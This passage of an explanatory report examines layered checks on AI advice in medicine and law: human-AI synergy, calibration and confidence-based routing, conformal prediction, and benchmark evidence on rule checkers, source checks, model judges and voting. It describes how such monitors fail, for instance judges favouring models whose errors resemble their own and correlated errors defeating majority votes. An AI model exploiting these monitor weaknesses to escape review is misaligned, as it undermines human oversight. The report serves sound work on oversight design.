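An organisation also has to use the right catch rate. The 30 remaining errors are probably harder than average, because the checker missed them. In the example with easy and hard errors, the second layer caught 60% of errors in general but only 37.5% of those the first layer had missed. At 37.5%, the quick review would leave about 27 errors instead of 20.

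### A computer aid for reading mammograms

In breast screening, a computer aid can mark features on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for a human reader to examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this pairing using methods from software reliability. They considered only patients who have cancer, so every failure in the model is a missed cancer.

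The designers of the aid intended readers to examine the film alone, then look at the marks and reconsider. If readers do this, a cancer goes unnoticed only when both reader and machine miss it, and the joint-miss equation gives the probability. (The reader can still notice a cancer and judge it harmless.) But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers follow this procedure. Readers may look at the film and the marks together, or take a feature more seriously because the machine marked it. The equation then no longer applies, because it assumes that neither layer influences the other on any given case.

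Their second model allows for influence of any kind. It needs the machine's miss rate for each class of case, and two failure rates for the reader, one when the machine has succeeded and one when it has missed. The following numbers describe no actual product, but Strigini and colleagues considered them realistic in scale:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in routine screening | 90% | 10% |
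| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails after the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails after the machine misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader fails overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Weighted by how common each class is, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Suppose engineers can cut the machine's misses tenfold, but for only one class. Doing so for easy cancers, which are nine times as common, lowers the overall figure to 18.7%, while doing so for difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. This is because readers do almost as well on easy cancers when the machine misses as when it succeeds, whereas on difficult ones a machine miss raises their failure rate by 50 percentage points. If the readers did not change, even a machine that never missed a cancer would leave 16.6% undetected.

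The model also shows how a trial can mislead. If one cancer in five in the trial is difficult, instead of one in ten, readers miss 23.5% of the cancers. An analyst can correct for the different mix using the miss rate for each class, but not using only an overall average.

But the machine may not account for all of those 50 percentage points. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class may contain some cases that are hard for both reader and machine and others that are easy for both. A reader who ignored the machine entirely would then still fail more often on the cases it missed, and improving the machine would not help. Readers might also become less attentive as the machine improved, which would change the other rates in the table.

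Rates differ between readers as well. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. The computer's prompts helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from harmless features, and hindered those who were better at it. A hospital that looked only at the average effect would not see that the prompts were making some of its best readers less accurate.

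### When a person and an AI can beat both

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, asked when a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone. They divided cases into groups within which the person and the AI each have a constant error rate. They assumed that the combination's error rate in each group depends only on those two rates and always lies between them. The combination can therefore never beat the better party within a group. It can outperform both overall only by relying more on the AI in groups where the AI is better and more on the person elsewhere.

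This rules out synergy if both parties' error rates are the same in every group, if one party is at least as good as the other in every group, or if the person gives the AI's advice the same weight in every group. A general instruction to "trust the system 70%" therefore cannot produce synergy under these assumptions, however good the system is.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient record, and the table gives the figures for each type in order:

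| Doctor's error alone | Algorithm's error alone | Weight on the doctor's own judgement | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 90% and 10% | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 25% and 75% | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 25% and 75% | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctors trust themselves where they are weak and the algorithm where it is weak, so their combined decisions are worse than either's alone. Sensible reliance lowers the error to 0.53, but the algorithm alone would still do better. In the bottom row, the doctors rely on the algorithm in the same sensible way, but their strengths differ more from the algorithm's, which produces synergy.

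Rearranged slightly, Donahue and colleagues' general condition explains these results. When the algorithm is the better party on average:

Combined error = algorithm's average error + (doctor's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the doctor − covariance

The covariance measures how much more weight doctors give their own judgement where the algorithm is weak relative to them. In the bottom row it is 0.175, so the combined error is 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.45. In the middle row it is 0.10, less than the 0.125 needed to make up for relying half the time on the less accurate party. Combining the two can still help when both find the same cases difficult, as long as their relative strengths vary enough from case to case and doctors adjust their reliance accordingly.

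Synergy is possible in this model only if at least one group does no better than under the doctor alone. For every group to gain, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor in every group, and then the algorithm alone would beat the combination. In the bottom row, the error for the second type of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This is serious if the types of record correspond to, say, men and women.

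The impossibility results assume that the combined error lies between the two individual errors, which is quite restrictive. They do not cover cases where the two errors cancel out. If a doctor grades a case 2, the algorithm grades it 4 and the truth is 3, their average is exactly right although both were wrong. The results also do not cover cases where exchanging information leads to an answer that neither party first proposed, a possibility that Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

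### Why two honest confidence scores are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that calibrated confidence scores alone can't settle who should decide each case. The theorem covers any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. They showed that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident party are each less accurate than the least accurate party in some settings.

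A small invented example shows how. A model and a radiologist assess 125 X-rays, and each gives every film either a 90% or a 40% probability of a nodule:

| Films | Model's probability | Radiologist's probability | Films that have a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 10 |

The model and the radiologist are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 films to which the model gives 90%, 90 have a nodule, and of the 25 to which it gives 40%, 10 do. The same holds for the radiologist. If each answers "nodule" whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right on 105 of the 125 films, or 84%. Following whoever is more confident gets 95 right, or 76%, because in this example the more confident one is wrong every time the two disagree. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

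Calibration does not measure how often the model or the radiologist is right at a given confidence when the other disagrees. A hospital that had recorded both sets of probabilities along with the true diagnoses could use those records to choose the best answer for each row of the table. It would then get 120 films right, or 96%, with the same model and radiologist.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires, besides calibration, either independence between the parties or data on how their predictions and the outcomes vary together. They favour collecting the data, because nobody can generally ensure that a person and a model err independently. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that simple rules usually fail in practice.

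The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. It is then safe to follow that party whatever the other believes, but 95% confidence is not enough. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A rule that rejects an X-ray because the file belongs to another patient comes close to this kind of override.

### Reviewers who count on each other

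The calculations so far assume that each layer's miss rates stay the same when another layer is added. That assumption may be wrong for people, who can put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Psychologists call this social loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected only the team's result to count, they cross-checked the automation less and individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than one person did.

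Such a drop lets more faults through even if errors are otherwise independent. Two inspectors who each find 70% of faults would together find 91%. If each found a quarter fewer, or 52.5%, the pair would find 77%.

The second person's effort also depends on whether they can see the first one's findings. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or one after the other in teams of two. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks showed no sign of reducing their effort. Those who could see the marks searched for significantly less time, though they found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments the teams found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can still help even when the second person puts in less effort.

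A machine partner can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images and then missed five in the last. Students who checked after the robot missed 1.7 of those five on average, about twice the 0.8 missed by students working alone.

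Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students paired with the robot looked with less attention, but did not measure attention directly. If so, an organisation that tracks review times, as LAAF suggests, could miss the problem.

### Finding the actual rates

Theory can identify which rates matter, but an organisation has to measure them in its own stack. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that engineers must measure, not assume, how far software failures depend on each other. Ferrario and colleagues add that synergy can be established only afterwards, by checking against known answers, and that nobody yet understands well how stable it is when the AI system is updated or its users learn.

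The organisation needs cases with known answers and a record of what the model, the checker and the reviewer each did on every case. Separate averages for each layer are not enough, because they leave out the covariance between the layers' errors. Researchers have measured some of the relevant quantities, such as the overlap between different models' errors and the catch rates of reviewers, but those figures are specific to the systems and people studied.

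Measuring very low joint miss rates takes many cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive trials without a failure. For a stack of checks, each trial is a piece of wrong advice that some layer has to stop. If one answer in ten is wrong, the organisation would need about 46,000 answers that it already knew to be right or wrong.

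## Using confidence to decide which cases a person sees

A hospital that can't afford to have a radiologist read every X-ray can use the AI system's confidence scores to decide which ones a radiologist reads. How well this works depends on how reliable the scores are, and language models do not provide reliable scores by default.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, lists several ways to do this. The model can give a percentage along with its answer or in response to a separate follow-up. The prompt can also include a threat of punishment for confident mistakes. Another option is to have the model express its confidence in words, which software then converts to a number.

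Token probabilities can be used instead. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their geometric mean, about 0.88, can serve as the score. But this score measures how predictable the wording is, so if a model splits its probability between "no nodule" and "lungs clear", each gets a low score even though they mean much the same.

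A third source is agreement among repeated answers, as in the LAAF example of asking the model one clinical question ten times. Repeating the question multiplies the computation required.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 published methods of estimating confidence in medical consultations. Ten used token probabilities, 13 used agreement and four used stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) rates stated confidence as the most practical, since it works without access to the model's internals and people can read the result. However, stated confidence is poorly calibrated without further training. Token probabilities become less reliable after the training on human feedback that developers use to make chatbots helpful.

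In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. OpenAI made its version generally available in October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, notes that users typically act on an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a person or a stronger model. The firm also tested whether the models gave the same answer when the options were reordered or the wording changed. Clef did so on only 67% of questions. Mammoth 27B did so on 99%, partly because it often declined to answer. Reordering the options or rewording the question can therefore also change which cases reach a person.

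### Calibrated scores that sort nothing

To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model reads 60 X-rays with 95% confidence and gets 51 right, which is 85%. It reads another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

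A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The next table compares three invented models. Each gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a person reviews the 20 with the lowest scores:

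| Scores | Calibration error | AUROC | Wrong answers among the 20 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 2, by chance |
| 0.60 for right answers, 0.50 for wrong ones | 0.41 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.975 for 80 answers (78 right), 0.60 for 20 (12 right) | 0 | 0.83 | 8 |

The top model is the earlier example, which is calibrated but can't discriminate. The middle model sorts perfectly, but a rule that sends every answer below 0.93 to a person would send all 100. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives a similar example. Its model scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 flags nothing.

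Moving the threshold fixes that kind of problem, but it can't make a model better at telling which cases contain failures. Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. They wanted at least 80% of flagged logs to contain a failure and at least 80% of failures to be flagged. Only three models could meet both targets.

### Correcting the scores on labelled cases

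An organisation can recalibrate a model's confidence scores if it has cases with known answers. *Position* (2026) points out that checking stated confidence requires correct answers from a source outside the model.

Temperature scaling, a widely used method that needs little computation, fits a single number, T. With two possible answers, the software converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), divides by T and converts back. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With T = 1.7, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.85, 0.99 becomes 0.94 and 0.70 becomes 0.62. The scores stay in the same order, so recalibration makes them more accurate as probabilities but no better at ranking cases.

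A few labelled cases can help correct a model's confidence scores. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), a decision model sorted messages into 77 categories. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44%. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. The figures don't carry over to X-rays because this is a software company's test on customer messages, but a hospital that had the diagnoses could run the same check in an afternoon.

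The confidence score also has to cover the whole decision. In one of the Artificial Analysis tests, models answered 15 questions about each document. The decision model Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of the answers right, but it got all 15 right for only 63% of the documents, which is about 0.97 to the 15th power. Errors add up in much the same way when a benefit claim depends on 15 extracted facts.

### Where to put the threshold

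Let p be the probability that the AI advice is right. If the software settles the case automatically, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If the case goes to a person, the organisation pays for the review and still bears some errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. So it should send the case to a person when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of review + reviewer's error rate × cost of an error

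Dividing by the cost of an error gives the threshold:

Send the case if p < 1 − reviewer's error rate − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 2:

| Reviewer's error rate | Send the case if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.78 |

The 0% row corresponds to the rule in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study of routing for court cases. That rule leaves reviewers' mistakes out of the calculation. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the rule sends them every case with confidence between 0.93 and 0.98, where review is not worthwhile.

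Miscalibration is expensive near the threshold. Suppose 1,000 cases have a stated confidence of 0.95, above the threshold of 0.93, so the software settles them all. If the scores are well calibrated, 50 decisions are wrong, at a cost of 5,000. If the true figure is 0.85, 150 are wrong and the cost is 15,000. Having people review the cases would have cost 7,000, with 2,000 for the reviews and 5,000 for the reviewers' 50 errors. The overconfident scores therefore add 8,000 to the cost, the equivalent of 80 errors.

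But the cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. If reviewers get 20% of these 1,000 cases wrong, review costs 22,000, and settling them automatically would have cost less. Setting the threshold using reviewers' average error rate across all cases can therefore put it in the wrong place, even when the AI's scores are perfect.

Public rankings of decision models are only a rough guide to which model to use for routing. Artificial Analysis scores each answer as 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the model's confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the document test, Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24% of documents right and Clef got 36%, but they tied on this score because Clef was confident in more of its mistakes. The score equals the payoff from answering or passing the case on, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, and very little of that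 range matters to a hospital with a threshold of 0.93.

### Settling only part of the caseload

Selective prediction is the name for letting a model answer some cases and abstain on the rest. Coverage is the share it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. Here are four points from the curve of an invented model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong:

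| Coverage | Errors among the cases settled | Selective risk | Errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 96 |
| 70% | 13 | 1.9% | 87 |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |

An organisation can work out how much of its work it may automate at a given error rate. With a limit of 2%, this organisation could automate about 70% of its cases.

Two models with similar AUROCs can have very different curves at the confident end, which is the part routing uses. In a sample of 200 court cases, Saka found that probabilities from the language model Claude Opus 4.8 allowed almost no cases to be automated at 95% accuracy. Recalibrated scores based on word frequencies allowed 42% to be automated, despite nearly the same AUROC. Saka fitted the recalibration for these curves on the same cases, so the 42% is probably optimistic.

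### Sending cases where the person is better

A confidence threshold ignores half of the comparison. It identifies the cases on which the AI is weak, which need not be those on which a person is stronger. Using the costs from before, consider two kinds of X-ray:

| | AI right | Radiologist right | Cost if automatic | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred films | 80% | 75% | 20 | 27 |
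| Unusual anatomy | 90% | 99% | 10 | 3 |

A confidence threshold of 0.85 sends the blurred films to the radiologist and files the others automatically, when it should do the opposite. Learning to defer avoids this by fitting the routing rule to records of the AI's answers, the person's answers and the correct answers. It applies the condition for synergy that Donahue and colleagues derived. Some versions also account for how many cases the reviewers have time for.

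The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to learn at which scores to rely on the AI and at which to defer to the clinician. On stored mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis triage, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

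An earlier system, by Gehrung and colleagues, routed slides from patients who might have Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. It sorted the slides into eight categories based on the finding and the level of confidence. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis*, five of these categories could be fully automated. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of renal cancer in computed tomography* reports an estimated 57% reduction in pathologists' workload, with no loss of accuracy.

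Both results come from stored data. The clinicians whose opinions CoDoC used had read those mammograms in an ordinary queue that included easy cases. Such records don't show whether they would read as well if the software sent them only the difficult ones. Bainbridge had this worry about operators who lose the easy parts of a job. Evidence from working practice is more encouraging for breast screening. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that triage halves radiologists' workload without compromising detection.

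### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one:

1. Take labelled cases that the model has not been trained on, for example 99 X-rays.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high value means that the truth was a surprise.
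3. Sort the values and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new X-ray, include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

A film with 85% for "no nodule" and 15% for "nodule" gets a set with one answer, and the software settles it. A film with 55% and 45% gets both answers and goes to a radiologist. (Research is divided on whether it helps reviewers to see the set.)

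The guarantee is that at least 90% of sets will contain the truth on average, provided that the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, roughly as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pile. It covers all sets together, not the one-answer sets alone. A set that contains both answers to a yes-or-no question can't be wrong, so all the misses fall among the sets with one answer. If 1,000 X-rays produce 100 misses and 500 one-answer sets, only 80% of the automatic decisions are right. In Saka, an untuned conformal rule with a target of 95% gave one answer in 29% of court cases, and that answer was right only 85.9% of the time.

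The average can also hide poor results for rare outcomes. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 89.8% of Saka's cases, so Saka set a separate threshold for each outcome. The error rate was supposed to exceed a set limit in at most 5% of random splits of the data. It did so in 1.5% of splits for violations but in 46% for no-violation cases, because there were too few of them. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 5%, an organisation needs at least 59 cases with no errors.

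The guarantee no longer holds when the cases change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model now gives the true answer a probability below 0.30 on a quarter of films. Coverage drops to 75%. The procedure doesn't detect the drop, because the software keeps using the 0.70 cut-off from the old scanner's films until somebody labels films from the new scanner.

### A test on human rights judgments

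Saka ran the most detailed recent test of confidence routing in law. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored each paragraph of facts, as did a simple model that used only word frequencies. Saka then combined the paragraph scores using various formulas.

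The formulas did not improve discrimination, the ability to rank violation cases above the others. In the main comparison, on 200 cases, AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.85. On the full set of 1,000 cases, scored by word frequencies, Dempster–Shafer combination, a method for merging uncertain evidence, had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, compared with 0.83 for a simple average. Combining the scores also worsened calibration. With Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the calibration error from 0.16 to 0.46.

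In one case, national courts had rejected an elderly man's claim to be recognised as a child's father because he brought it too late, and the Court found a violation. The language model gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.79. But another formula for combining the scores started from the base rate of 89.8% and counted any paragraph below that as evidence against a violation. It produced 0.12, a confident but wrong prediction of no violation.

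For the final routing test, Saka dropped the worst formula, recalibrated the scores and set the separate thresholds. This version used word frequencies and no language model:

| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cases settled automatically | 29% | 14% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Errors sent to a person | 72.1% | 96.3% |
| Errors that random selection of as many cases would send | 71% | 86% |

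The bottom row follows from the top one and isn't in the study. Sending a random 86% of cases to a person would send about 86% of the errors. The untuned scores did almost no better than random selection, and the tuned ones were usefully better, though by less than 96.3% suggests. The accuracy of 96.8% should be compared with the 89.8% that answering "violation" every time would achieve. Saka's study had no human reviewers, so an error counted as caught if its case was selected for human review, whether or not a reviewer would have noticed it.

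A routing method can look safer just because it automates fewer decisions. In an earlier comparison, routing by a language model's combined paragraph scores sent about 87% of errors to a person, compared with about 68% when routing used the model's own probability. But it settled only about 21% of cases automatically, compared with 51–59%. Calculated from Saka's figures, about one in five of those settled cases was wrong, compared with about one in seven or eight when routing used the model's own probability.

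Saka then proposes a cascade in which the word-frequency model would handle every case, the language model would rescore only the uncertain ones, and a person would decide those that remained uncertain. This would save money, but Saka did not test it. If the word-frequency model, the cheaper of the two, were confident but wrong about a case, neither the language model nor the person would see it.

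### Models that guess

A model can also route a case to a person without any score, by declining to answer. Current models vary widely in how often they do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis uses to measure this. The test now has 3,000 questions in fields that include health and law. The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

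In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave these results:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 170 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. An organisation that relied on refusals to find the doubtful cases would be better off with a Gemini model, even though people would have more cases to review. The figures in the last column, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, follow from the firm's published scores.

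The rate also varies between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November it had risen to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at high effort but 4% at medium effort, according to the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. So a hospital that updates its model or changes a setting may also change how many cases reach its staff.

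The guess rate doesn't measure calibration, because a model that guesses can still be used for routing if it gives its guesses a low confidence, such as 20%. Recalling facts from memory is also a different task from reading a scan or a case file.

### The errors that no reviewer sees

Every rule in this section lets some confident errors through without review, so reviewers can't correct them or easily find out about them. If people only check cases below the confidence threshold, all the new labels come from those cases, and a calibration temperature fitted to them may be quite wrong for scores above the threshold.

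The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases. In the earlier example, the software gave scores of 0.95 that should have been 0.85. If it settles 10,000 such cases, reviewing a random 2% means 200 reviews, at a cost of 400. About 30 of the 200 would be wrong, compared with about 10 if 0.95 were correct, and that difference is hard to miss. Leaving the fault in place would cost 80,000 over the 10,000 cases.

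Reviewing the sample does very little for the patients in the other 9,800 cases unless the hospital acts on the result, by raising the confidence threshold or rechecking the old readings. A sample of this size can also easily miss rare errors. If one confident reading in 1,000 is wrong, 200 reviews will probably find no errors. The hospital would have to review about 3,000 readings without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

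Reviewers should read the sampled films without seeing the AI's answer, because automation bias may otherwise lead them to miss the errors the sample is meant to reveal. Even then, the radiologist and the software may both miss a nodule behind a rib, so the hospital also has to follow up some of the patients whom both cleared.

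## Benchmark tests of automatic checkers

Before it routes a case, an organisation can put the AI advice through verification layers, which researchers usually test on benchmarks. Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. The main kinds of checker would handle the recommendation like this:

| Checker | What happens to the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Software calculates the maximum dose from weight and kidney function, and blocks anything higher |
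| Source check | Software splits the text into claims, retrieves a guideline passage for each, and flags claims that the passages don't support |
| Model judge | A second model receives the case and the recommendation, and marks it acceptable or not |
| Vote or debate | Several models answer separately and the majority wins, or they exchange arguments first |
| Tiers of agents | A first group of models reviews the case, and passes it up to another group if one of them raises a flag |

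### Fixed rules and calculations

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and a fluent explanation can't change it. But someone has to be able to write down what counts as an error, and rules can fail without anyone noticing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such failures in software that automatically rewrote the instructions for AI systems, mostly in contract review.

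One rule compared the passage an AI system quoted from a contract with a reference passage. It divided the number of distinct words the passages shared by the number of distinct words across both, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference is a clause of 20 distinct words, an answer that quotes only the eight decisive ones scores 0.4 and fails, even though a lawyer would accept it.

Another fault made a broken system look better. When the software could not parse a model's replies, it silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5. Since 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software adopted the broken version. An X-ray system that recorded unreadable reports as "normal" would have a similar fault, and its accuracy might look excellent if most patients were healthy.

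### Checking claims against sources

A source check is only as good as the passages it retrieves. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 written radiology questions to 34 models and varied the material that came with each question. They counted an error as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. These are averages over the 34 models:

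| Material supplied | Right answers | High-risk errors | Risky errors given with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so 94.1% is a ceiling that a hospital could not expect to reach in practice. Automatic searches raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points over no material, compared with 20.6 points for the clinicians' explanations. The multi-step search gave more right answers than the single search, but also more confident, risky errors.

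Wind and colleagues supplied the material before the models answered, so they tested the sources rather than a checker that compares finished advice with those sources. A checker that retrieved the same passages would still start from the same weak evidence.

Source checks also can't detect what the advice leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 medical consultation tasks, found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. If the guideline supports every claim in the advice, a source check passes the advice even if it fails to mention an urgent scan. Catching such an omission requires a list of what the advice should contain.

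### A second model as judge

A model judge could in principle detect a missing scan, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) compared judges' error counts with those of experts. Most combinations of model and prompt overcounted significant errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more. When the researchers planted errors, the judges detected most of the false findings but undercounted the missing ones.

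Judges can also misjudge how serious a fault is. In Wahi's examples, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though a memory fault would have crashed it under heavy use. A human expert gave it 1. In a contract test, the AI system correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

Rewriting the judge model's instructions did not help. Over four rounds of revisions, its exact agreement with the reference scores for code quality fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then kept the same criteria but had the judge give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This change is easy to make and worth copying, though most of the reference scores came from another model, which had been tuned to match human experts.

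The choice of judge also affects the result. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

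Judges also use scales differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between model judges on absolute scores was 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that holds back any advice its judge scores below 4 would have to set that limit again if it changed judges.

### Why several models are worth fewer votes

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

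Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to four-option questions, and a second model also gets 50 of those questions wrong. At the 60% rate, the two models give the same wrong answer to about 30 of them, so software that flags only disagreements misses those errors. If the second model picked its wrong answers at random, the software would miss about 17.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did models that were more accurate, whoever made them. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form:

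Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the models' probabilities. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. If an organisation replaces both its model and its checker with better ones, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the figures may have changed.

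Voting has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. From the average correlation between their errors, 0.391, Kohli calculated how many independent voters would carry as much information:

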